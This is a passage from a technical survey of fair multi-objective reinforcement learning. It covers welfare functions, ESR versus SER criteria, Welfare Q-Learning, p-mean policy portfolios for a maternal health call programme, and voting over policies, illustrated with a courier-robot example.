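A policy that depends on accrued rewards has another drawback. An agent normally doesn't need rewards once it has stopped learning, but an agent with such a policy does, so somebody must keep measuring them, as Vamplew and Foale (2026) point out in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*. The courier, for example, would need a working noise meter on every run.

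In their example, the first step gives (4, 0) or (0, 4) at random, the second offers a choice between the same two rewards, and utility is the smaller of the two totals. An agent that can see its rewards always picks the one it lacks and gets a utility of 4, while one that can't see them picks wrongly half the time and averages 2. Switching to a learned model of the rewards after training doesn't help, because the model predicts the average, (2, 2), whichever reward arrived. If the real rewards will be missing later, Vamplew and Foale recommend training the agent on the model's predictions from the start. In a version of the example with an extra option, such an agent would learn to take a safe (3, 3). In a fully deterministic environment, a fixed policy reaches each state with the same total every time, so the agent may not need to see the rewards.

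### How hard the problem is

Fan and colleagues prove that no method can be both fast and exact in general, unless P = NP. Suppose a family must divide a set of indivisible heirlooms, which its members value differently, so as to maximise Nash welfare. An agent could assign one heirloom per step, with one action for each possible recipient. Giving heirloom $j$ to person $i$ earns a reward of $u_{i,j}$, that person's value for it, on objective $i$ and zero on the others. A policy that maximises the Nash welfare of the total rewards therefore gives the family an optimal division.

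The division problem was already known to be APX-hard, which means that even approximating the answer is intractable beyond a certain accuracy. Learning the policy must be at least as hard, even if nothing in the environment is random.

The proof concerns ESR, the average welfare of single runs. Fan and colleagues cite earlier work that can efficiently compute an optimal randomized policy under SER, which applies Nash welfare to average returns. SER may be easier because it in effect makes items divisible. In the heirloom example, tossing a coin for a clock gives each of two people half a clock on average, but ESR evaluates each toss separately, and in each one somebody gets no clock.

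Peng and colleagues later gave an algorithm that computes an approximately optimal policy for ESR in pseudopolynomial time if the welfare function is smooth and the number of objectives is fixed. This means that the running time is polynomial in the values of the numbers involved, such as the length of a run. A naive method would have to consider every possible history, and the number of histories grows exponentially with that length. The result doesn't contradict the hardness proof, which sets no limit on the number of users.

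### Welfare Q-Learning

The algorithm that Fan and colleagues proposed in 2022, Welfare Q-Learning, avoids enlarging the table with accrued rewards. Each entry $Q(s,a)$ is a vector with one estimate per user. To update an entry, the algorithm finds the next action $a^*$ with the highest $W(\gamma Q(s',a^*))$ and moves the entry towards $\mathbf{r}+\gamma Q(s',a^*)$. To choose an action after $c$ steps, it maximises

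$$W\big(\mathbf{R}_{\text{acc}}+\gamma^{c}Q(s,a)\big)$$

Accrued rewards thus affect the agent's choices but not the values it learns, and the table is only $n$ times the usual size.

A policy can do much better if it takes into account the rewards users have already accrued. In one of the paper's examples, one of $n$ users, picked at random, receives a reward of 1, and the agent then gives 1 to every user except one it chooses to leave out. If it leaves out the user who already has a reward, everyone finishes with 1 and Nash welfare is 1. Otherwise the user left out finishes with nothing and Nash welfare is 0. A stationary policy, which depends only on the current state, makes the right choice with probability $1/n$, so with four users its average Nash welfare is 0.25.

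In the taxi test, each episode lasted 10,000 steps and the researchers averaged scores over 50 runs. Welfare Q-Learning had the highest Nash welfare and the second-highest utilitarian score. A linear method, with the best weights the researchers could find, had the highest utilitarian score, but its Nash welfare was the lowest because no weights made the taxi serve every route. A version of Welfare Q-Learning that ignored accrued rewards did worse than the full version on both measures. If the algorithm ignores accrued rewards, the taxi can be fair only by driving one long loop through all the routes. With the full algorithm, it can serve one route for a while and then move to another.

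A simpler method, which trained a separate policy for each route and rotated among them every 227 steps, performed almost as well. The researchers had to search for that interval, and the comparison does not account for the search. Rotation did less well in their other test, where an agent collects gold, gems and swords that appear at random on a 5 × 5 grid, because an agent following the gold policy ignores a gem next to it.

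Welfare Q-Learning again had the highest Nash welfare there. The researchers also raised the value of a sword from 10 to 50. The linear agent, which had neglected swords, then collected them at the expense of gems, while the Nash agent gathered much the same mixture as before.

These results support using accrued rewards, but the courier's week exposes a weakness in the learning rule. When the algorithm updates its values for Thursday, it treats the robot's choice on Friday as depending only on Friday's rewards, which favor B. The same assumption carries back to Monday, where B ranks first. Since B adds the same amount to everybody's total, it ranks first again on every later day. The algorithm would therefore run B all week for a GGF of 25, although 29 is possible. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that their values are not guaranteed to be optimal.

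They claim to prove that the values converge, but the proof appears to contain an error. It requires that a small change in the table cause only a small change in the update, which isn't always true. Suppose two actions have estimates of (1, 4) and (4, 0.99). The first has the higher Nash welfare. If 0.99 rises to 1.01, the second does, and the first component of the value passed back jumps from 1 to 4. The algorithm may still converge in practice. It seems to have done so in the tests, though it learned more slowly as the number of routes grew.

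Chouaki, Beynier and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Categorical Deep Q-Networks*, consider the method useful only for small state and action spaces. They instead use a neural network to predict the whole distribution of future vector returns for each action. The agent adds its accrued reward to every possible return, applies the utility function to each total and averages the results, which is ESR by definition. Chouaki and colleagues report better policies than existing methods from less experience. However, the network has to cover every combination of values, and 20 levels per objective give 400 combinations for two objectives and 160,000 for four. Their convergence theorem also requires a limit on the utility function's slope, which rules out Nash welfare because its slope grows without limit near zero.

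### What SER and ESR decide

With one run per day, whether the courier should mix A and C or keep to B depends on the criterion. With the GGF, the 40/60 mixture scores 5.80 under SER and 4.36 under ESR, while B scores 5.00 under both. Kim and colleagues find the same pattern in a two-step problem with Nash welfare. The average returns of a fifty-fifty lottery have a product of 25, so under SER it is better than a sure option with a product of 16. Under ESR the sure option is better, because the lottery's product is only 9 in each run.

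ESR favours B only because a run lasts one day. If a run lasts a week, ESR prefers two days of A and three of C, which scores 29, while B scores 25. Even choosing between A and C by an independent coin toss each morning averages 26.5. So a designer who sets the length of a run also decides how long a person can be badly off before it counts as unfair. The shop can probably make up for a slow Tuesday on Wednesday, but the resident may not be able to make up for lost sleep.

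Mertens and colleagues argue that several timescales can matter at once. A toxic dose may harm a worker within a day, over a month or over years, so they add a criterion that applies utility to each day's dose. They then train an agent on the product of all three criteria. This agent gives the least skilled worker the most toxic task even more often than the SER agent does.

The paper's numbers make it doubtful that ESR protects people who would be sacrificed under SER, even though the ESR agent spread the risk over all three workers. Without noise, equal sharing gives each worker a monthly dose of about 406, just over the threshold, and the three utilities add up to about 1.4 under the paper's S-shaped utility function. If the least skilled worker does the most toxic task every day, that worker's utility falls to almost zero, but the other two each get nearly 1, so the sum is almost 2.

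The sacrifice also scores higher under ESR, so the ESR agent probably protected the third worker only because it failed to find the best policy. The plain sum is the more likely cause of the sacrifice. The GGF with the courier's weights would score equal sharing at 0.47 and the sacrifice at 0.40.

A designer can also use a different criterion at each level. Kim and colleagues study objectives of the form $G(\mathbb{E}[F(\mathbf{R})])$, where $\mathbf{R}$ is the vector return of a run, $F$ computes several utilities for that run and $G$ combines their averages. If $F$ contains the stakeholders' individual utilities and $G$ is the system utility, the resident's utility is computed separately for each day, including the bad ones, before averaging, while fairness between people depends on their long-run average utilities.

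### Fair chances and fair outcomes

Welfare economists debated a similar choice decades earlier. John Harsanyi argued in 1955 that a society that is rational about risk and respects its members' preferences must maximise a weighted sum of their utilities. In 1967 Peter Diamond objected with a case that amounts to two people and one prize. Society can give the prize to the first person outright or toss a coin for it. The unweighted sum of expected utilities is the same either way, but Diamond thought the coin toss was better because it gives the second person a fair chance.

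SER with the GGF or Nash welfare favours the coin toss, as Diamond does, because average utilities of (0.5, 0.5) score higher than (1, 0). ESR scores tossing a coin and giving the prize outright equally, because one person ends up with the prize and the other with nothing either way.

The case against Diamond rests on a principle of rational choice that Harsanyi applied to society as a whole. It holds that a lottery between two equally good outcomes is exactly as good as either one. The loser of a coin toss ends up with as little as someone who never had a chance, and if the toss itself were valuable, there would seem to be a reason to toss again as soon as the coin landed. A defender of Diamond can reply that the loser has already had a fair chance, and that society should consider this, much as the taxi should consider which routes it has already served.

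ESR satisfies Harsanyi's principle about lotteries, but it can select a policy that every stakeholder likes less than another available one. The shop, the office and the resident all expect 5.8 from the mixture and 5 from B. If each of them cares only about their own average, all three would choose the mixture, but a robot that maximises the expected GGF would still run B. SER with the GGF would choose the mixture, but it would treat a lottery as better than either of the policies in it. By Harsanyi's theorem, only a weighted sum avoids both problems. With equal weights, the sum selects C, which leaves the shop with 3.6 every day.

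## A maternal health programme: choosing among welfare functions

On the mixed street, C has the highest average utility and B has the highest minimum, so somebody has to choose a welfare function before the robot can choose a policy. Most work on reinforcement learning for several stakeholders takes that function as given. In *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, Kim, Moondra and colleagues start from a family of welfare functions and compute a small set of policies that includes a nearly best policy for each function. People can then compare a few policies instead of arguing about which welfare function to use.

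The main case is a telephone programme in India. The non-profit ARMMAN sends enrolled mothers weekly automated voice messages with health information. Health workers also call some of the mothers to keep them listening, but they can make only a limited number of calls each week.

The researchers model this as a restless multi-armed bandit, a problem in which many separate processes keep changing whether or not the agent acts on them, and the agent can act on only a few at a time. Each mother is one process, and the agent decides whom to call. A mother counts as engaged in a week if she listens for more than 30 seconds. The simulation covers 2,100 mothers over 12 weeks and uses ARMMAN data from January 2022.

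By default, the agent receives a reward of 1 for each engaged mother. But health workers may want to prioritise some groups, such as older women or women on low incomes. The researchers used an existing method to turn priorities stated in ordinary language into 200 reward functions, and obtained a policy for each. As with the taxi, there is one objective per stakeholder. The priorities are those a health worker might have, rather than any the mothers stated.

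The study is a secondary analysis of existing data. It compares those 200 pre-trained policies in simulation, and no portfolio was used to choose which mothers got a call.

### The p-mean family

For positive utilities $u_1,\dots,u_n$, the p-mean is

$$M_p(\mathbf{u})=\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}u_i^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p}$$

The formula breaks down at $p=0$ and $p=-\infty$, where the limits are Nash welfare and the minimum. The lower $p$ is, the more the result depends on the people with the lowest utilities. The courier's three policies score as follows:

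| $p$ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (average) | 5.50 | 5.00 | 6.00 |
| 0 (Nash welfare) | 4.56 | 5.00 | 5.66 |
| −1 | 3.67 | 5.00 | 5.32 |
| −2 | 3.05 | 5.00 | 5.02 |
| −2.1 | 3.01 | 5.00 | 4.99 |
| −∞ (minimum) | 1.90 | 5.00 | 3.60 |

The choice switches from C to B as $p$ falls from $-2$ to $-2.1$. Probably no resident would have a firm opinion on which of those two values is right.

*An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning* (Cousins, 2021) derives the family from requirements that are mostly standard in welfare economics. They include efficiency and impartiality, which the GGF also satisfies. Welfare must not jump when utilities change slightly. If some people get the same utility from two options, the level of that utility must not affect which option ranks higher, a condition called independence of unconcerned agents. Multiplying everyone's utilities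 by the same number must not change the ranking either.

Together with the conditions before it, independence of unconcerned agents forces the ranking to agree with a sum $\sum_i f(u_i)$ for some increasing function $f$. The condition on common scale then leaves only powers and the logarithm for $f$. Cousins adds two conditions that fix the units: doubling every utility doubles welfare, and welfare is 1 when everyone's utility is 1. Only the p-means satisfy all of these conditions. The Pigou-Dalton principle, a weaker form of the equity condition on the GGF, then limits $p$ to at most 1.

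The minimum is not quite a valid welfare function, because gains to anyone but the worst-off do not change it. *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning* (2024) includes both the minimum and the average as limiting cases of valid functions.

Cousins concludes that the p-means are effectively the only reasonable family, but that seems too strong. The GGF fails only independence of unconcerned agents. For example, suppose the shop and the office can have either 4 each or 3 and 6.5, and the resident gets the same either way. With the courier's GGF weights, the equal split scores higher if the resident has 1 (2.20 to 2.15) but lower if he has 10 (4.60 to 4.75). A supporter of the GGF could accept this, because how badly off the shop is may well depend on how everyone else on the street is doing.

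There are other families of welfare functions. *Utilitarian or Quantile-Welfare Evaluation of Social Welfare?* (2025), a paper on health cost-effectiveness, considers ranking outcomes by a quantile of the utilities, such as the median. The minimum is the limiting case.

The ranking of policies under every p-mean except the average also depends on where zero is set. According to *Lecture Notes on Fair Division* (2018), the sum is essentially the only rule of this kind whose ranking stays the same when a constant is added to all of one person's utilities. If everyone on the courier's street gained 10 under every policy, the choice at $p=-2.1$ would change from B back to C.

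### Finding a portfolio by line search

Let $v(\pi,p)$ be the p-mean welfare of policy $\pi$, and let $v^*(p)$ be the highest welfare that any permitted policy achieves at that $p$. An $\alpha$-approximate portfolio, for some $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, is a set of policies such that for every $p$ from $-\infty$ to 1, at least one policy $\pi$ in the set has

$$v(\pi,p)\ \ge\ \alpha\,v^*(p)$$

With $\alpha=0.9$, the portfolio contains a policy that achieves at least 90% of the best possible welfare for whichever $p$ people choose. The definition works under both SER and ESR, and the health study uses SER.

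There are infinitely many values of $p$, so an algorithm cannot check them one at a time. It can avoid this because p-means are monotonic: for any fixed utilities, $M_p$ never falls as $p$ rises. So $v(\pi,p)$ never falls for any policy, and neither does $v^*(p)$. Now suppose that a policy's welfare at the lower end $a$ of some interval is at least $\alpha$ times the best welfare at the upper end $b$. Then for every $q$ between them,

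$$v(\pi,q)\ \ge\ v(\pi,a)\ \ge\ \alpha\,v^*(b)\ \ge\ \alpha\,v^*(q)$$

A single comparison between the two ends therefore covers the whole interval. This would not hold if welfare could dip in between.

The algorithm starts at $p_0=-\ln n/\ln(1/\alpha)$, where the p-mean is so close to the minimum that the best policy for $p_0$ is good enough for every lower $p$. It stores that policy and searches for the largest $p$ up to which it can guarantee that the policy is good enough. It first compares the two ends of the interval from $p_0$ to 1. If the comparison fails, it finds the best policy at the midpoint $q$ and tests whether $v(\pi,a)\ge\sqrt{\alpha}\,v^*(q)$. If so, it raises the lower end to $q$; otherwise, it lowers the upper end to $q$. The factor $\sqrt{\alpha}$ is stricter than correctness requires, but it leaves a margin that guarantees the search will finish.

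When the comparison between the ends succeeds, the algorithm moves to the upper end $b$. If $b$ is below 1, it stores the policy that is best at $b$ and searches again from there.

For the courier with $\alpha=0.9$, $p_0$ is about −10.4. B is best there and scores 5 at every $p$. The search then runs like this:

| $p$ examined | Best policy and welfare | B must score at least | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
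| 1 | C, 6.00 | 0.9 × 6.00 = 5.40 | B falls short, so try midpoints |
| −4.71 | B, 5.00 | 0.949 × 5.00 = 4.74 | Raise the lower end to −4.71 |
| −1.86 | C, 5.06 | 0.949 × 5.06 = 4.80 | Raise the lower end to −1.86 |
| −0.43 | C, 5.51 | 0.949 × 5.51 = 5.23 | Bring the upper end down to −0.43 |

The two ends are now −1.86 and −0.43. Since 0.9 × 5.51 = 4.96, B is good enough up to −0.43. The algorithm stores C for that point, where C scores 5.51. This is above the 5.40 required to cover the rest of the range, so the portfolio is B and C.

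With $\alpha=0.8$, B would have passed the first comparison, because it needs a score of only 4.80. B alone achieves at least 0.83 of the best score for every $p$. Its ratio is lowest under the plain average, where it scores 5 and the best score is 6. C alone reaches only 0.72, because of the shop's utility under the minimum.

### Why a few policies are enough

Kim, Moondra and colleagues prove that the number of policies in the portfolio is

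$$O\!\left(\frac{\ln\kappa}{\ln(1/\alpha)}\right)$$

where $\kappa$ is the ratio of the highest possible reward to the lowest. The proof comes down to counting jumps. Whenever a search stops short of 1, the best achievable welfare at the new $p$ is at least $1/\sqrt{\alpha}$ times what it was at the old one. Welfare cannot grow by more than a factor of $\kappa$ over the whole range, so there is room for only so many jumps. Written out, the limit is $1+2\ln\kappa/\ln(1/\alpha)$. If the highest reward is ten times the lowest and $\alpha$ is 0.9, that allows 44 policies, however many stakeholders there are.

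The bound on the portfolio's size does not depend on the number of stakeholders because the family of welfare functions is narrow. *Provably Small Portfolios for Multiobjective Optimization with Application to Subsidized Facility Location* (Gupta, Moondra and Singh, 2025) studies portfolios for problems such as where to put pharmacies, with one cost for each group of residents. A portfolio that covers all weighted sums of $N$ costs can need exponentially many solutions in $N$. For a one-parameter family that runs from the total cost to the highest cost, about $(\log N)/\varepsilon$ solutions are enough to come within a factor of $1+\varepsilon$ of the best. But a p-mean portfolio gives no guarantee for someone who thinks the shop should count double, because every p-mean treats stakeholders symmetrically.

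The bound also assumes that every reward is strictly positive. The health programme's default reward is 0 for a mother who is not engaged, and the taxi's reward for a misplaced drop-off is −10. The guarantee on quality still holds if every stakeholder's total is positive and the solver is exact, but the formula for the portfolio's size does not strictly apply.

### Results on the health programme and the taxi

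To test a portfolio, the researchers took its best policy at each of 1,000 values of $p$, divided that policy's welfare by the best available welfare, and recorded the lowest ratio. They compared the line search with a heuristic that needs less computation but has no guarantee. The heuristic finds policies for $p = p_0$ and $p = 1$, then repeatedly finds one for the midpoint of whichever interval seems worst covered. They also tried policies trained for random values of $p$, and policies picked at random.

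These are the lowest ratios for the health programme. Each solver call finds the best policy for one value of $p$, and the heuristic makes one call per policy.

| Policies in portfolio | Calls by line search | Line search | Heuristic | Random $p$ | Random policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.924 | 0.938 | 0.716 | 0.479 |
| 2 | 7 | 0.982 | 0.938 | 0.941 | 0.545 |
| 5 | 30 | 0.994 | 0.982 | 0.957 | 0.635 |
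| 7 | 69 | 1.000 | 0.990 | 0.953 | 0.667 |

One policy achieves at least 92.4% of the best welfare for every $p$ tested, and seven policies achieve all of it to three decimal places. The heuristic reaches 0.990 with seven calls, while the line search makes 69.

"Best" here means the best of the 200 policies. Finding an optimal policy for 2,100 mothers is intractable, so each of the 200 uses the Whittle index, a heuristic that estimates the gain from calling each mother in her current state. The policy then calls the mothers with the highest estimates.

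Making fewer calls also helps little in this experiment. Given estimates of each group's average reward under the 200 policies, finding the best policy for any $p$ takes a fraction of a second, and the researchers did it for 1,000 values to check their results. Fewer calls would matter more if each one required training a new policy. The health case does show that the portfolio can be small.

The line search also did well on a simulated disaster in which an agency divides aid among 12 clusters of neighbourhoods. It reached 0.998 with four policies after 43 calls. The heuristic stayed at 0.921 from its second policy to its fifth, so the guarantee is sometimes worth the extra computation.

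For the taxi environment, the researchers trained policies with Welfare Q-Learning, and the ratio fell from 0.97 with three policies to 0.87 with eight, then rose to 0.99 with ten. The 0.87 breaks the guarantee, because the researchers had set $\alpha$ to 0.9 for the portfolio of eight. A drop alone would not break it, since the eight policies need not include the three. The researchers think the likely causes are randomness in the learning algorithm and the difficulty of finding exactly optimal policies. That is plausible, since the proof assumes an exact solver. But some of the error may be systematic, because Welfare Q-Learning would miss the best policy on the courier's five-day week even without randomness.

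### Choosing from the portfolio

A policy can have a ratio close to 1 and still cause a large loss for one group. If ten groups have equal utilities and a policy cuts one group's utility by 80% without affecting the others, the average falls by only 8%, so the policy is within a factor of 0.92 at $p=1$. It would do badly at low $p$, so it could not be the only policy in a good portfolio, but a larger portfolio could include it for values of $p$ near 1. People choosing from a portfolio therefore need to see what happens to each group. For one portfolio of three policies, the researchers show each policy's effect by age and by education, relative to a policy trained on the default reward.

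With a portfolio, somebody still has to make the ethical choice, but from a short list. In the health case that would be ARMMAN's staff. Gupta and colleagues see an advantage in this, since decision-makers can discuss where the pharmacies would go instead of debating modelling choices. *Bayesian Optimization for Building Social-Influence-Free Consensus* (Adachi, Chau and colleagues, 2025), which studies group decisions such as where to hold a conference, assumes a facilitator who sets the rule. It uses a GGF with one parameter $\rho$, where each person's weight is $\rho$ times that of the next worse-off person. On the courier's street, B wins if $\rho$ is below about 0.51 and C wins if it is above. The portfolio of B and C happens to cover this family too, but whoever chooses between them still decides how much the shop may lose for the resident's sake.

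A portfolio does not replace a coverage set, because preferences can change. A is missing from the courier's portfolio because no p-mean favours it under the original preferences. Once the resident has his day job, A becomes best for every $p$. The average utility is then 6.7 under A and 5.2 under C, so the portfolio's guarantee drops from 0.9 to 0.78. A robot with the two-level design could build a new portfolio from its stored Pareto front, and each solver call would again be a quick search through a list.

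### Harsanyi's argument for a weighted sum

A decisive argument for one value of $p$ would make a range unnecessary. The best-known candidate, from Harsanyi's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), supports a weighted sum, which with equal weights ranks policies the same way as $p=1$.

Harsanyi assumes that each person ranks lotteries by expected utility, and that society does too. He also assumes that if everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, society is indifferent between them. It follows that social welfare must be

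$$W=\sum_{i=1}^{n}a_i u_i+c$$

with fixed weights $a_i$ and a constant $c$. The weights are positive if society also prefers one lottery to another whenever somebody prefers it and nobody objects.

In the proof, welfare can depend only on people's expected utilities, because society is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every individual is. Society also ranks lotteries by expected utility, so the welfare of a lottery must be the average welfare of its outcomes, weighted by probability. A function that preserves these averages must be linear, apart from an added constant.

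The minimum, for example, can make society prefer one option to another when every stakeholder is indifferent between them. The courier's lottery of 40% A and 60% C gives everyone an expected utility of 5.8. Suppose a policy D gives everyone 5.8 for certain. All three stakeholders are indifferent between D and the lottery, so society should be too. The minimum scores D at 5.8. But it scores A at 1.9 and C at 3.6, so a society that used the minimum as its welfare function and ranked lotteries by expected welfare would score the lottery at 0.4 × 1.9 + 0.6 × 3.6 = 2.92. The sum gives 17.4 for both.

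Adachi and colleagues cite Harsanyi in support of "positive linear combinations" of utilities. They count the minimum and the GGF among these because each is a weighted sum once one knows who is worst off. This is too broad, because the weights in Harsanyi's theorem stay the same for every option, while those of the GGF and the minimum can change.

Even if one accepts its assumptions, the theorem does not determine the weights, and equal weights mean little unless people's utilities are on a common scale. The theorem also concerns utilities that represent choices between lotteries, and these may not measure how well people's lives go, an objection Amartya Sen and John Weymark raised against Harsanyi. Suppose that $x_i$ is person $i$'s wellbeing and that everyone is risk-averse and ranks lotteries by the expected value of $\sqrt{x_i}$. Harsanyi's sum is then $\sum_i\sqrt{x_i}$, which ranks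 outcomes that involve no risk exactly as the p-mean of wellbeing with $p=0.5$ does. So the theorem does not require a designer to use $p=1$ unless the numbers in the reward vector already reflect people's attitudes to risk.

Egalitarians can also reject one of Harsanyi's assumptions. Diamond's coin toss is an argument against requiring society to rank lotteries by expected utility. Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve, whom *Reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen–Weymark Debate on Utilitarianism* cites, argue instead against deferring to what everyone prefers before the uncertainty resolves. All three of the courier's stakeholders would take the lottery over B, but whichever policy the lottery selects, somebody will end the day below 5 and wish the robot had run B. On this view, a planner who knows this in advance shouldn't treat their unanimous preference as decisive, because it depends on nobody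 knowing who the loser will be. A defender of Harsanyi can answer that people accept risks like this all the time, and that a planner who overrules all the stakeholders has to explain on whose behalf the planner is acting.

### When stakeholders disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's result also assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities. The health study makes the same assumption, since it calculates every policy's value from one model of how mothers respond to calls. Two officials with the same values would still disagree about the portfolio if they disagreed about whether calls work for older mothers.

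*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) studies two people who jointly own a machine and hold different beliefs. In its example, Alice and Bob have a robot that will find a cake and either give it all to one of them or cut it in half. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red through the robot's camera, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green.

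Cutting the cake gives each of them 20. If the robot instead gives all of it to Alice when the cake looks red and to Bob when the cake looks green, each of them expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this plan.

A robot that always maximises the same weighted sum of Alice's and Bob's utilities cannot carry out the bet. Whatever the cake's colour, the robot splits it if Alice's weight is between 1/3 and 2/3, gives it to Bob if her weight is lower, and gives it to Alice if her weight is higher. At exactly 1/3 or 2/3, the robot can break ties by colour, but either Alice or Bob still expects a utility of at most 20. Critch shows that every fixed weight leaves at least one of them worse off than under the bet.

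For a Pareto-optimal policy, the machine has to let the weights move. After taking actions $a$ and observing $o$, it should maximise

$$w_1P_1(o\mid a)\,\mathbb{E}_1[U_1\mid o,a]+w_2P_2(o\mid a)\,\mathbb{E}_2[U_2\mid o,a]$$

Here $P_j$ and $\mathbb{E}_j$ are person $j$'s own probabilities and expectations, and $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the weights they agreed on at the start. With equal starting weights, a red cake multiplies Alice's weight by 0.9 and Bob's by 0.1. Giving her the whole cake then scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, while cutting it scores 20, so she gets it all. Whoever predicts the machine's observations better gains influence over what it does. If both hold the same beliefs, their relative weights don't change and the formula reduces to Harsanyi's.

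One objection is that the bet appeals to them only because at least one of them is mistaken. If the cake really looks red with probability $q$, Alice gets $30q$ on average and Bob gets $30(1-q)$. Together they average 30 whatever $q$ is, while cutting the cake gives them 40. Economists call this spurious unanimity. Critch's framework partly answers the objection by assuming that each person knows what the other believes and has already decided not to change their mind. He also worries that parties who find a shared machine unattractive will get separate ones that compete, and a machine that refused the bet for their own good would look worse to both. The objection seems to me much harder to answer for a public health programme, where the people who bear the losses did not place the bet.

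Pareto optimality does not determine the starting weights either. Critch points out that a machine that serves Alice and ignores Bob is Pareto optimal, although Bob would never agree to it. They still have to bargain over $w_1$ and $w_2$, and each has a reason to exaggerate how well they could do without a deal.

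## Warehouse monitoring: voting over policies when utilities cannot be compared

The numbers in a utility function have no natural scale. If the shop on the courier's mixed street doubled all its utilities, it would still rank A above B and B above C, and it would accept the same lotteries among them. But the robot might choose a different policy:

| Welfare function | Choice with the original utilities | Choice with the shop's utilities doubled |
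|---|---|---|
| Sum | C (18) | A (25.6) |
| Minimum | B (5) | C (6) |
| GGF | B (5.00) | C (6.60) |
| Nash welfare | C (5.66) | C (7.13) |

With the shop's utilities doubled, the sum selects the shop's favourite policy. The minimum and the GGF select its least favourite, because the shop now appears better off. Doubling does not change the policy that Nash welfare selects, but that choice still depends on where zero is set. If the shop subtracts 3 from each of its original utilities, Nash welfare selects A.

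### Comparing one person's utility with another's

Each welfare function relies on some comparison between people. Using the sum requires knowing whether the shop's loss from a change is larger than the resident's gain, and using the minimum requires knowing who is worse off. The GGF requires both comparisons because it sorts the utilities and then adds them.

Many economists have doubted that such comparisons mean anything. Lionel Robbins argued in 1932 that introspection does not let anyone measure what goes on in another person's mind. Kenneth Arrow, the founder of modern social choice theory, took the same view and worked with rankings alone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, Amartya Sen disagreed, arguing that a planner may be justified in using comparable measures of welfare, and may even need them.

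Harsanyi thought that the weights in his sum could have an objective basis or rest on value judgements, depending on how much factual information we have about the people concerned. Nebel describes a different answer from the philosopher John Broome. When people judge that the resident's sleep counts for more than the shop's faster deliveries, they are already comparing the two benefits, so they do not need to measure them separately first. That seems to describe accurately how a town council would decide, but it does not help a designer whose council cannot agree.

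Designers usually normalise the utilities instead, rescaling everyone's numbers by the same procedure. The courier example already does this, because each person's preference weights sum to 1. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) uses this convention and another, in which the squares of the weights sum to 1. Both describe the same preferences, so the choice doesn't change how one person ranks the policies, but it can change the result when several people's utilities are combined. Under the second convention, the office's utilities grow by 41% and the other two stakeholders' by 10%, and the GGF then selects C (5.86) over B (5.68).

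Another common method gives everyone 0 for their worst available policy and 1 for their best. Doubling or shifting a utility then has no effect, but the result depends on which policies are available. With only A, B and C, the sum of the rescaled utilities is highest for C, at 2.00 against 1.50 for A. Suppose an engineer adds a slow, noisy policy with a return of (4, 0). Everyone likes it less than A, so nobody would choose it. But it widens the range of the office's and the resident's utilities, which shrinks the rescaled gap between C and A for both of them, and A now wins by 2.06 to 2.00.

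Engineers who train language models on several rewards often normalise each reward by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. *MPO* (2025) describes this as particularly important when maximising the minimum reward. If one reward is always lower than the rest, the minimum depends on that reward alone.

*Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) shows that the most widely studied ways of aggregating expected-utility preferences are all sums that differ only in their implicit unit of utility. Normalisation therefore puts everyone's utilities in a common unit, but somebody has to choose that unit, and the choice can determine how much each person's preferences count.

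### Policies as points in a polytope

Voting avoids the problem because a ballot records only an order. In a Borda count, for example, each voter gives an option one point for every option they rank below it, and the option with the most points wins. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) applies voting rules to policies. Its model has one objective per stakeholder and assumes that the system knows each stakeholder's reward function only up to scale and shift. This assumption is natural if the system has inferred the rewards from behaviour, because doubling or shifting the rewards would not change the behaviour.

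Alamdari and colleagues test their method on a warehouse problem with 243 states and six actions, which has about $10^{189}$ deterministic policies. Listing them all for a vote is impractical, so they measure a share of all possible policies instead of counting them.

They first describe a policy by its occupancy measure $d_\pi(s,a)$, the share of time the system spends in state $s$ taking action $a$. If the courier robot chooses among A, B and C each morning, its occupancy measure is the share of days on which it runs each one. These shares sum to 1, so the possible policies form a triangle. The three corners are the policies that run A, B or C every day, and every other point is a mixture.

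With more states, the shares must also fit how the environment moves between states, so that in the long run the system enters each state as often as it leaves. All these conditions are linear equations and inequalities, so the possible occupancy measures form a polytope, a flat-sided shape that usually has many dimensions. Its corners correspond to deterministic policies, as *Online Learning for Dynamic Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Mechanism in Unknown Environments* (2025) notes.

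Stakeholder $i$'s expected return is a weighted sum of the occupancies:

$$J_i(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}d_\pi(s,a)\,R_i(s,a)$$

The policies that a stakeholder finds equally good therefore lie on a flat slice through the polytope, with worse policies on one side and better ones on the other. The policy's rank for that stakeholder is the share of the total volume on the worse side:

$$F_i\big(J_i(\pi)\big)=\frac{\text{volume of policies that } i \text{ likes no better than } \pi}{\text{volume of all policies}}$$

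The rank is also the probability that the stakeholder likes $\pi$ at least as well as a policy drawn uniformly from the polytope. In the courier's triangle, running B every day has a rank of 0.25 for the shop, 0 for the office and 0.48 for the resident. If the shop doubles its utilities, the slices and ranks stay the same. The ranks apply to expected returns, so this is an SER approach, and it assumes that people will accept random mixtures.

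### A policy that everyone ranks fairly high

A policy is $q$-quantile fair if its rank is at least $q$ for every stakeholder. Alamdari and colleagues describe such a policy as in everyone's "top $q$-fraction", but their formula requires it to be at least as good as a share $q$ of all policies, so a higher $q$ is more demanding. The max-quantile rule is to find the highest $q$ that some policy can achieve.

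On the courier's street, the max-quantile rule gives a mixture that uses A on about 46% of days and C on the rest. The mixture's rank is 0.60 for the shop and the resident, and 0.90 for the office. Any change that raised the shop's rank would lower the resident's. The mixture with the highest GGF is similar, with A on 40% of days, but the max-quantile rule does not require comparing utilities between stakeholders.

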